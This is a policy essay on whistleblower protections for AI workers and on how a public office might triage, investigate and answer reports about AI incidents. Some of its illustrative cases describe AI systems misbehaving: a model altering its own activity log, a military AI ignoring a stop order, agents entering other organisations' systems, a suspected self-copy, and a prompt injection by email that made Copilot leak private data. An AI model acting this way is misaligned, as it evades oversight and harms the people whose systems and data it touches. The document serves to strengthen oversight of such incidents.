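California's general whistleblower law covers every employee who has reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and may not punish them for doing so. The protection applies even if they are wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief.

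Suppose an accountant at an AI company learns that managers hid a critical safety incident from the state. The accountant can report it because hiding it broke the law. But if the accountant learns that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, and the company has broken no law, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the accountant for reporting it, though it would protect a member of the safety team who did. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read "covered employee".

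Neither law covers contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of flaws. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members, but legislators removed them in early September 2025, weeks before the bill became law. The expert panel that advised the governor had recommended protecting contractors too.

SB 53 protects some warnings made before harm occurs, although San Francisco Public Press lists it as offering no such protection. The law covers a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", but only if the harm would meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe and all come from a single incident. LawAI points out that a model that might kill hundreds of people at different times could fall outside that definition. If an OpenAI employee had predicted the attack on Hugging Face exactly, the predicted damage would have been far below the threshold, so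 the warning would probably have been unprotected unless the company was also breaking the law.

SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses.

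Employees need only good faith to use the channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that if someone reports in good faith but without reasonable cause, and the company works out who they are and fires them, they can't sue under SB 53's ban on retaliation even though they used the channel properly.

If employees who qualify show in court that a report probably contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This rule is meant for disputes like one at OpenAI in January 2026, in which the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali and colleagues note that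 almost nobody could prove retaliation in her case. But the burden of proof shifts only if the law protected the original complaint, and a child safety problem that breaks no law is unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more.

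### New York, the EU and Congress

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), her office can enforce laws on data security, fraud and hacking as well as the RAISE Act, so the office may be able to act on a break-in by an AI agent that doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident.

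The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk points out, so workers must rely on New York's general law. That law is broader than California's because it protects contractors as well as employees and covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the danger breaks no law and threatens only one person. In November James announced a unit to enforce AI safety laws, though it was still hiring (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Until the unit has staff who understand AI, a technical warning could go unread or be misunderstood, much as OpenAI's email was in Australia.

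The EU's AI Office opened its own channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a company the office supervises can use it, including contractors and shareholders. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office should acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the matter, and report back on any action within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

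At first the channel offered confidentiality but no automatic legal protection against retaliation. That protection was due to start on August 2, 2026, when reports about the AI Act came under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. The directive also protects disclosures to the press in some urgent cases or where the whistleblower risks retaliation, according to Koivula and Koch. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that the directive helps only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco who sends the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe may have only confidentiality as protection.

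The US has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment had not reached a vote as of August, according to Sayidali and colleagues. According to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections but would override some state AI laws.

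Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It would also ban blacklisting, as the National Whistleblower Center explains, and stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far but want it to go further. They are also advocates, since one of them, Karl Koch, founded AIWI.

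A narrower bill introduced in October would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The bill might suit an employee who knows a company is misleading customers about its chatbot.

It is hard to tell how much people use the existing channels. Neither New York's alert nor the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the number of reports received.

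### Blake Lemoine as a hard case

Whistleblower laws suit an engineer with a documented safety failure, but Blake Lemoine had a claim that almost no expert believed and evidence that couldn't support it. He was testing Google's LaMDA chatbot for hateful or discriminatory output when he became convinced that it was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he sent executives a document with excerpts from his conversations with it. Google reviewed his concerns and told him the evidence didn't support them. He looked for a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee, and gave his story to *The Washington Post*. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July.

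A good channel would have handled the claim, the evidence, the breach of confidentiality and the ridicule separately.

Nobody had an agreed test for sentience, so no reviewer could have settled the claim. A reviewer could still have told Lemoine how much his transcript should change anyone's mind:

odds after = odds before × *P*(transcript | sentient) / *P*(transcript | not sentient).

If a sentient chatbot and one that had only learned to imitate human writing would each produce a transcript like Lemoine's 90% of the time, the fraction is 1 and the transcript doesn't change the odds that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had also told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. GEIPAN's investigators avoid such leading questions with UFO witnesses. A reviewer could have asked LaMDA, in the same friendly tone, to explain why it wasn't sentient. If it agreed to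 that too, Lemoine's transcript would mainly show that LaMDA went along with the person asking.

Lemoine had assembled the published interview from several sessions, so a reviewer would have needed the original logs and the version of the model he used. The evidence was also worth keeping because it showed that a chatbot had persuaded one of its own testers that it was a person. Whether or not LaMDA was a person, that was a useful warning about how such a product might affect customers.

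Google's complaint about confidentiality was fair, since it had answered Lemoine before he went to the press and no company can let each employee decide which internal documents to publish. But the people who answered him worked for Google. An independent panel that could question LaMDA under a confidentiality agreement might have satisfied him, or at least given him another place to take his concern before he went to the *Post*. Google could also have disciplined him for publishing while stating that he had been free to raise the concern.

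Current law would probably not have protected him for reporting his main claim, even to California's attorney general, because a sentient chatbot isn't in itself a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

Some of the ridicule was unavoidable because Lemoine gave interviews under his own name, but a reporting channel can avoid adding to it. Lemoine told *The New York Times* that people at Google had repeatedly questioned his sanity. If so, colleagues would have learned that reporting something strange about a model could lead to questions about their mental health, which some pilots also fear when reporting UAP. A better response would have described the weakness in the transcript without commenting on Lemoine himself.

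### Who may receive secret information

Most useful reports about AI contain confidential information. Whether an employee may share it depends on what kind of secret it is and who receives it.

Trade secrets include training methods and model weights. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for disclosing one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or excuse breaking into a computer to obtain the secret. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that violate no law, a gap criticized in the 2024 letter. SB 53 fills part of that gap for covered employees, since suing one of them over a protected report would probably be retaliation.

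Confidentiality agreements cover much more than trade secrets, including what a manager said in a meeting. In California, a frontier developer can't enforce such an agreement to block a report that SB 53 or the state's general whistleblower law protects. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies from using agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. Neither rule would have let Kokotajlo criticize OpenAI in a newspaper.

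An employee can often report an incident without disclosing company secrets. For example, the statement "On May 3 the model altered its own activity log, and the director of testing decided to continue" reveals no weights or training methods. From it, a regulator can work out which records to demand and use its own legal powers to obtain them, so the employee doesn't have to copy any files.

Classified information is much more dangerous to disclose. The Pentagon announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so some staff at those companies may see failures that they can't legally describe to most of their colleagues. Reporting such a failure to California's attorney general could be a crime if nobody in that office had the right clearance. SB 53 wouldn't help much, because it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

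Such an employee can go to the inspector general of the agency that runs the project, who investigates wrongdoing within it. For intelligence work, a 1998 law also provides a route to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven more days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Federal contract law protects contractors' employees who tell certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it doesn't let them give classified details to someone without clearance. AARO has broader access than most of these recipients, because people who qualify can give it information about UAP that is classified at any level.

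### Answering a reporter without revealing the secret

A person who reports something secret may hear nothing back, and silence looks the same whether an investigator spent six months on the case or threw it away. A recipient with clearance can do better if the reply would be identical whatever the investigation found. In symbols, every possible reply *r* must satisfy

*P*(*r* | the report was right) = *P*(*r* | the report was wrong).

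Suppose an engineer without full clearance reports that a military AI system ignored an order to stop. The recipient could write:

> A reviewer with the necessary access has finished checking your report. I can't tell you the result, and I send this same message whatever it is. If you have new information, or think we may have misunderstood you, you can reply using your case number. Your report remains protected if someone retaliates against you for making it.

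The office has to word its replies carefully, because "We obtained the records you described" would confirm that the records exist. Timing can also reveal whether a report was accurate. If the office dismissed mistaken reports in ten days but took four months to handle accurate ones, the engineer would know from a quick reply that the report was wrong. The office could send every reply a fixed time after the report arrives, say 120 days, and still act on urgent dangers at once.

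An office could also send every reporter an identical message without opening any of the reports, so someone independent with the same clearance should check a random sample of cases and publish how many the office had examined. A reporter who holds the right clearance should get a fuller answer in person.

### Bad faith, anonymity and the company's interests

AI companies feared for their trade secrets and worried that broad protection would invite misuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more might take unfair advantage. Some employees would surely use a report to delay a dismissal or hurt a rival.

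Restricting protection by job title is a poor way to stop false reports. SB 53 covers a safety engineer with a grudge but not an honest contractor who finds a dangerous flaw. Requiring reasonable cause works better, because someone who invents a claim has none and so isn't protected. Limiting protected disclosures to officials and people inside the company also reduces the damage a false report can do, since it doesn't immediately become news. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. Congress has also applied the "substantial and specific danger" standard to government employees for decades.

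The EU's channel largely solves the problem of asking anonymous reporters follow-up questions by giving them a secure inbox. The reporter logs in without giving a name, reads the AI Office's questions and answers them. A California company needs something similar to send its monthly updates to a person it can't identify. The arrangement fails if the reporter never logs in again, so the first form should include a question about which records an investigator ought to preserve.

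The facts in a report may also identify the reporter, which is harder to prevent. If only five people attended a meeting, the company can guess who described it. A regulator could make the guess much harder by asking for the records of 20 meetings instead of one. SB 53's gap in protection for reporters who had only good faith matters most in small teams, where reporters are easiest to identify.

Employees who suspect that internal channels serve the company are partly right. A company that hears of a problem first can fix it, but it can also prepare its lawyers or move the employee to another project. The directors who read the quarterly reports may also own company stock. Covered employees in California don't have to try the internal channel first, and those whose reports accuse senior managers would usually be wise to go outside the company.

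Sometimes only the company can act in time. If an AI agent is attacking another organization's servers, the company's security team can shut it down in minutes, while a regulator might not read a report for days. Officials might also be able to do little with a warning, even if the employee who gave it is fully protected. LawAI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that the emergency office lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior.

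Strong external channels may also improve companies' internal ones. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites research finding that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. It also notes that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

### Retaliation, and what keeps people reporting

Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Mitchell later said she had been terrified that she would never get another job in technology. San Francisco Public Press found that the AI insiders who testified to Congress or signed the 2024 letter had continued their careers, while some Meta whistleblowers were unemployed for years. The people who signed or testified were unusually prominent, so their experience may not reassure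 a junior engineer.

Larger studies of other workplaces give very different rates of retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied fraud cases at large American companies and found that 82% of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 2010, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. Exposing a major fraud threatens a company much more than most reports do, which probably explains some of the difference. An AI employee who reports a catastrophic risk may be closer to the employees in the fraud study.

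In the same federal survey, employees gave more weight to whether a report might save lives than to whether it would bring them punishment or reward. This suggests an office can encourage reports by acting on them and telling people when it has. The EU's three-month deadline and California's monthly updates are useful for this reason, as long as staff receive more than a form letter whenever secrecy allows it.

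Updates can't remove the financial risk of reporting. SB 53 protects salaries and benefits but doesn't explicitly cover the loss of equity, which is what Kokotajlo was threatened with. For an employee with $2 million in vested stock, a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000. A state could remove most of that risk by forbidding AI companies to cancel vested equity because someone criticized them or made a protected report.

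## A triage procedure for AI reports, worked through with numbers

Suppose a public office receives 1,000 reports about AI systems in a year from customers, families, engineers and companies. This example uses invented numbers to show what each step of a triage procedure requires and where it can fail. A real office would have to use its own figures.

| Step | What enters | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
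| Danger check | 1,000 reports | 15 that need action the same day |
| Receipt | 1,000 reports | A case number for every sender |
| Merging of duplicates | 1,000 reports | 700 separate cases |
| Cheap first test | 700 cases | 350 resolved, 50 confirmed as real events, 300 unsettled |
| Investigation rule | 300 unsettled cases | 100 for expert review, 200 closed as insufficient data |
| Expert review | 150 cases | 105 resolved, 40 with insufficient data, 5 unexplained |

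Altogether, the office closes 455 cases as resolved, 240 as insufficient data and five as unexplained. It then replies to every sender and reopens a case if new evidence arrives.

### The first day

A member of staff reads every report on the day it arrives and asks only whether someone could be hurt before the office finishes reviewing it. At five minutes each, 1,000 reports a year take about 83 hours. If a hospital technician writes that an AI agent is deleting patient records, staff call the hospital and the agent's developer before deciding whether they believe the technician. They then send the report through the remaining steps, because an alarming report still needs evidence.

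The receipt gives the case number, the next step and a date for the reply. *Identifying barriers and benefits of patient safety event reporting toward user-centered design* describes a small survey of hospital staff, who wanted to know whether a manager had received their report, who was reviewing it and what had happened since. Ten of the 16 had received no feedback on their cases or couldn't remember any. The receipt also includes a question about whether the sender has published the problem or is about to. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients need this information to set priorities, but only two of the 12 reporting systems they compared collected it.

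On the same day, staff ask the company to preserve its logs. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and normally kept nothing under its agreements with some approved customers. If the office took five weeks to open a report, the logs could already have been deleted.

Staff then merge reports of the same event. They compare the apparent causes first, so that they don't record a new failure as an old one, and they keep every original report. A second independent witness makes a report more credible, but 50 reports from people who read about the event in the same online post don't.

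### When a check is worth its cost

If *p* is the probability that a report is real, *L* the loss that a check could avoid and *c* the cost of the check, the office should investigate when

*pL* > *c*.

| Report | *p* | *L* | *c* | *pL* | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is copying a hospital's records | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| A tutoring app tells children to skip meals | 5% | $200,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
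| A chatbot misstated one customer's refund | 60% | $300 | $2,000 | $180 | No |

Checking the hospital report is worth $3,000 more than it costs, even though the report is almost certainly wrong. The refund report is probably right, but checking it is worth too little to justify spending $2,000, although it would justify spending $50.

*L* is often smaller than the harm in the report. If the company has already withdrawn the product, proving what it did may prevent little further damage. The office might still investigate to help someone get compensation, but this rule wouldn't justify doing so.

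Another weakness of the rule is that a sender could exploit it by exaggerating the harm. If someone writes that a model is about to kill a billion people, *L* becomes so large that the report would outrank every other one at almost any probability. Staff should therefore base *L* on what the check could prevent, and *p* on how often similar reports have proved real. If more cases pass the rule than the office can investigate, it can start with those where *pL* is largest compared with *c*.

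### Cheap tests first

A cheap test might show whether a quoted log entry appears in the company's records, or whether the same prompt still produces the same answer. Suppose a $50 test clears 80% of unfounded reports like the hospital one and wrongly clears 2% of real ones. About a fifth of the reports then go on to the $2,000 check, and the average cost per report falls from $2,000 to $458. Wrongly cleared reports add an average loss of $100, so the office saves just over $1,400 per report. The share of real reports among those that reach an expert rises from 0.5% to 2.4%.

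The saving depends on how many real reports the test wrongly clears. If it clears more than about 31% of them, the office would do better to skip it. Some tests can confirm a report but can't rule one out. Finding a quoted log entry in the company's records supports the report, but a missing entry doesn't disprove it, because the company may have deleted it. The office should never treat a case as resolved because such a test found nothing, which is why it keeps its 300 unsettled cases apart from the 350 in which it found a cause. Software can help rank the unsettled cases. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) describes models that rank the warnings from a program-analysis tool so that analysts can start with the most consequential ones.

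Reports from important people need the same test, though staff may want to skip it. Suppose a vice president reports hearing from colleagues that a model altered its own logs, and a temporary contractor sends in the altered file. The contractor's report is better because someone can check the file in minutes. A senior job can make a report more credible if it gave the sender access to the evidence, so reviewers should record how the sender knows ("saw the log" or "heard from a colleague") instead of the sender's job title. Some Air Force commanders with high rank and top-level access believed the Yankee Blue hoax.

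Good writing is no substitute for evidence either, as curl's false reports showed. Reviewers should score the evidence before they see who sent it.

### What software can sort

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight AI models to rate the severity of 240 software flaws whose ratings the vendor and the researcher had already agreed on. With prompts alone, the best setup chose the right level 49.58% of the time, compared with 39% for always answering "medium". Extra training on other bug reports raised the best result to 56.25%. Every prompt-only setup overrated at least 45% of the reports. The models tended to treat harm a flaw might cause as harm the researcher had demonstrated.

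Most of these models were old, including GPT-4o, and current ones probably do better. But Feng and colleagues saw a more advanced model make the same mistake. The report said that users could change an email address without a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the researcher had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10. After the team rewrote the report to separate the researcher's observations from their claims, the score fell to 4.2, closer to a published rating. This is one example, but an office can easily put two boxes on its form, one for what happened and one for what the sender thinks could happen.

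Underrating a serious report is more dangerous. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on bug reports from Eclipse, a programming tool. One model failed to label 31% of the critical reports as critical, and another, Llama 3, failed on 64%. Llama 3 still put 95% of the critical reports somewhere in its top levels, but with a realistic mix of reports, those levels would contain about 74% of the total. Reading only those levels would save the imaginary office 22 hours a year and miss one critical report in 20, so it makes sense for a person to read every report. An office with 100,000 reports would save more than 2,000 hours and might decide differently.

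Software did better in a study of radiation treatment. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) tested how well two models picked out high-severity incidents, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.85 and 0.74, and people scored 0.81. Using two models together is a limited safeguard. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), agreement between two models was fairly reliable for messages that needed only self-care, but not for those that needed urgent review by a clinician.

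On this evidence, the office could let software move a report up the queue, but not close it.

### Three outcomes and three replies

The office needs to split the 455 resolved cases into the 17 in which experts confirmed a serious AI failure and the 438 in which it found a minor fault or an ordinary cause. If it published only the total, readers might think it had explained away 455 complaints.

A reply can reject a claim and still treat the sender with respect. In a resolved case, a woman thought that a chatbot had read her email:

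> You reported that the assistant had read your email. The company's logs show it had no access to your inbox. It mentioned your trip to Lisbon because you had typed the dates on March 3 and its memory feature was on. The product doesn't show where such details come from, and we have told the company that this is confusing. You can delete stored details in the settings. If the assistant mentions something you never typed, please send us the conversation and we will look again.

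In a case with insufficient data, the office must not imply that the sender was wrong:

> You reported that an AI agent deleted your firm's invoices on May 12. We can't tell whether it did. The provider had already deleted its logs when we asked for them, and your backup shows only that the files were missing by May 13. We are keeping your report. A log from your own computer, or a similar report from another customer, could be enough to reopen the case.

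In an unexplained case, the event may be real even if the sender's explanation is wrong:

> You reported that a model had copied itself to another server. We confirmed that an unknown file appeared there during the test. It doesn't contain the model, so we don't think the model copied itself. We repeated the test 50 times and still can't explain the file. "Unexplained" means that we have good evidence of what happened but haven't found the cause. It isn't evidence for any particular theory. We will review the case in six months and write to you again.

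In each reply, staff state what they checked and what would change their minds, so the sender can dispute specific points. For secret cases, the office would send the same message whatever it had found.

Hospital staff often give the lack of a response as a reason to stop reporting. A junior doctor quoted in *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African hospitals, said there was "not much motivation" to fill in forms without knowing what happened to them. Staff in *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, found a newsletter about safety improvements too general and wanted to hear about their own reports.

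There is less evidence that replies bring people back. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a pilot of changes to incident reporting, including feedback to nurses. The nurses liked the scheme, but their survey answers barely changed, and the time needed for each report rose from 10 minutes to 15.5. *Conducting a Cluster RCT on Medication Safety in Nursing Units* (Nuckols, Seferian and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial designed to compare reporting rates in units with and without the scheme, which is a better test than asking nurses whether they like it. An AI office could run its own trial by choosing at random which senders also get a telephone call and counting who reports again.

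### Re-examining rejected reports

The office has set aside 678 cases, the 438 with minor or ordinary causes and the 240 with insufficient data. Some of those decisions will be wrong, and nobody will find out which ones unless someone reviews the cases.

HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), an audit by the official inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, shows how large the problem can be. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime, which officers should do only when further information shows that no crime took place. About a fifth of the decisions (664) were wrong, including more than 200 about rapes. In over 800 cases, inspectors found no evidence that the police had told the victim. The imaginary office avoids this last failure by replying before it closes a case.

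To estimate its own error rate, the office can re-examine a random sample of rejected cases. If a share *r* of all rejected cases is real, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

When the true rate *r* is 1%, the chance of finding no real cases in a sample of 300 is about 5%. If reviewers find none in 300, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For a sample of *n* cases with none real, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

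Re-examining 300 cases at $2,000 each would cost $600,000, twice what the office spent on expert review. The office could re-examine 60 a year instead, but one year with no errors found would show only that the error rate was below about 5%. Showing that it was below about 1% would take five such years. By then both the AI systems and the reports about them might have changed, so several offices would do better to pool their samples.

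Even if only 1% of rejected reports are real, that can be too many. When $1 million is at stake and an investigation costs $2,000, investigating is worth the money if the chance that the report is real exceeds 0.2%. Showing that the rate was below 0.2% would take a sample of about 1,500 rejected reports with no real ones among them. The office should therefore take a larger share of its sample from rejected cases with high stakes.

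It should also sample each closing category separately, because mistakes can cluster in one category, where an overall average would hide them. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, a later review by the renamed inspectorate, estimated that police recorded 94.8% of reported crimes between 2023 and 2025, but only 51.9% of those that officers had closed as "antisocial behaviour personal".

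The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every real report they see. If they share a blind spot with the people who first rejected a report, they will reject it again. Suppose everyone in the office has learned to treat strange messages between AI agents as harmless glitches, and reviewers recognize only one in five real reports. Finding no real reports in a sample of 300 then shows only that the error rate is below about 5%. If reviewers can't recognize any real reports, finding none is no evidence about the error rate, whatever the sample size.

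Reviewers from outside the office who don't know the original decision are less likely to share the office's assumptions. The office can also slip old reports of confirmed incidents into the sample, with the names and dates changed, and count how many the reviewers catch. This still wouldn't show whether the reviewers miss kinds of failure that nobody has confirmed yet.

The FBI relied mostly on its field offices to review terrorism assessments it had closed between 2014 and 2016. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2020), 6% of the assessments needed more work, which doesn't mean that 6% involved real threats. Field offices flagged 92% of the assessments that needed more work. Headquarters found the other 8% even though it was required to check only a sample of the offices' reviews, so the offices had probably missed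 more.

The FBI then left nearly 40% of the flagged assessments untouched for 18 months. When it acted on them, some led to full investigations. An AI office should give every case it reopens a named investigator and a deadline. It should reopen cases in any category, including resolved ones, when a sender supplies new evidence, a similar report arrives or analysts get a better tool.

Audits seem to have helped the police. Their crime-recording rate rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 94.8%, though HMICFRS also credits changes to the recording rules, and there was no comparison group. Officers also recorded some crimes unnecessarily (about 2.3%), sometimes "just in case". Staff who fear an audit may likewise send too many cases to experts, so the office should sample the cases it pursued as well as those it rejected.

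### A record in two parts

The office keeps a sealed record of each case for investigators and publishes a summary with the same case number. Here are the record and the summary for an invented case.

| | Sealed record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Engineer's name and contact details | A person with direct knowledge |
| Time | May 14, 2:10 a.m. | May |
| Event | Full activity log, including the password used | An agent entered a supplier's system during an internal test |
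| Cause | The test's design and the file containing the password | Staff had left a working password in the test files |
| Outcome | Reviewers' names and notes | Resolved, serious failure confirmed |
| Withheld | Nothing | The test's design, until a review in 12 months |

The summary can leave things out, but the office must never replace them with something false. When secret U-2 flights caused UFO sightings, the Air Force blamed ice crystals. It could have said instead that it had identified the objects but would not name them. That might have hinted at a secret aircraft, but it would have left the rest of the files believable.

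The public version of the audit of the FBI is a good model because it blacks out the number of assessments but keeps the percentages, so readers can see how serious the failure was. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest that incident reports for AI agents contain redacted logs, while companies keep the full logs for investigators.

Removing names may not be enough to protect a source. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that someone had tried to anonymize. Before publishing, the office could ask someone who knows the industry, but not the case, to guess the source. An independent reviewer with access to both parts should also compare them in a random sample of cases and publish how often the summary was misleading.

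### Where the UFO comparison breaks down

Investigators usually can't reproduce a UFO sighting, but AI systems often leave logs, and investigators can often run the same model again on the same task. The office therefore asks companies to preserve evidence on the first day. The request should cover the logs, the exact model version and its settings, because developers replace models quickly and a newer version may behave differently.

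A failed rerun is weak evidence against a report. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, investigators who try 100 times will miss the behavior 37% of the time. They need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The accused company usually holds the evidence, so it could benefit from deleting logs if missing logs always led to a verdict of "insufficient data". The office should record why each case lacks data and publish separate counts of cases where the evidence never existed, where the company deleted it and where the company refused to provide it. A high count wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since some customers pay for services that store nothing, but it would show legislators where the office needs more power to demand records.

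A company may fix a problem without revealing its cause. Researchers discovered that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, disclose private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but according to Ezell and colleagues, the public notices left out the details that would explain why the assistant followed the email's instructions. The office can confirm an incident like this without being able to tell other developers how to prevent it, so it should record separately whether the event happened and whether it knows the cause.

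The biggest difference between AI reports and UFO reports is that serious AI incidents have been confirmed, while no government has publicly confirmed an exotic UFO. Blue Book's staff could expect almost every sighting to have a harmless explanation. Staff who expected the same of AI reports would have been wrong about the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website. Confirmed incidents also let the office estimate its base rate and test its reviewers with real examples.

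They also change what the office should do with its five unexplained cases. A report of a strange light in the sky could sit in a file for years without much risk, but thousands of customers may be using the model behind an unexplained AI report. The office should immediately warn the developer and anyone else running the model, describing what happened without guessing at the cause.
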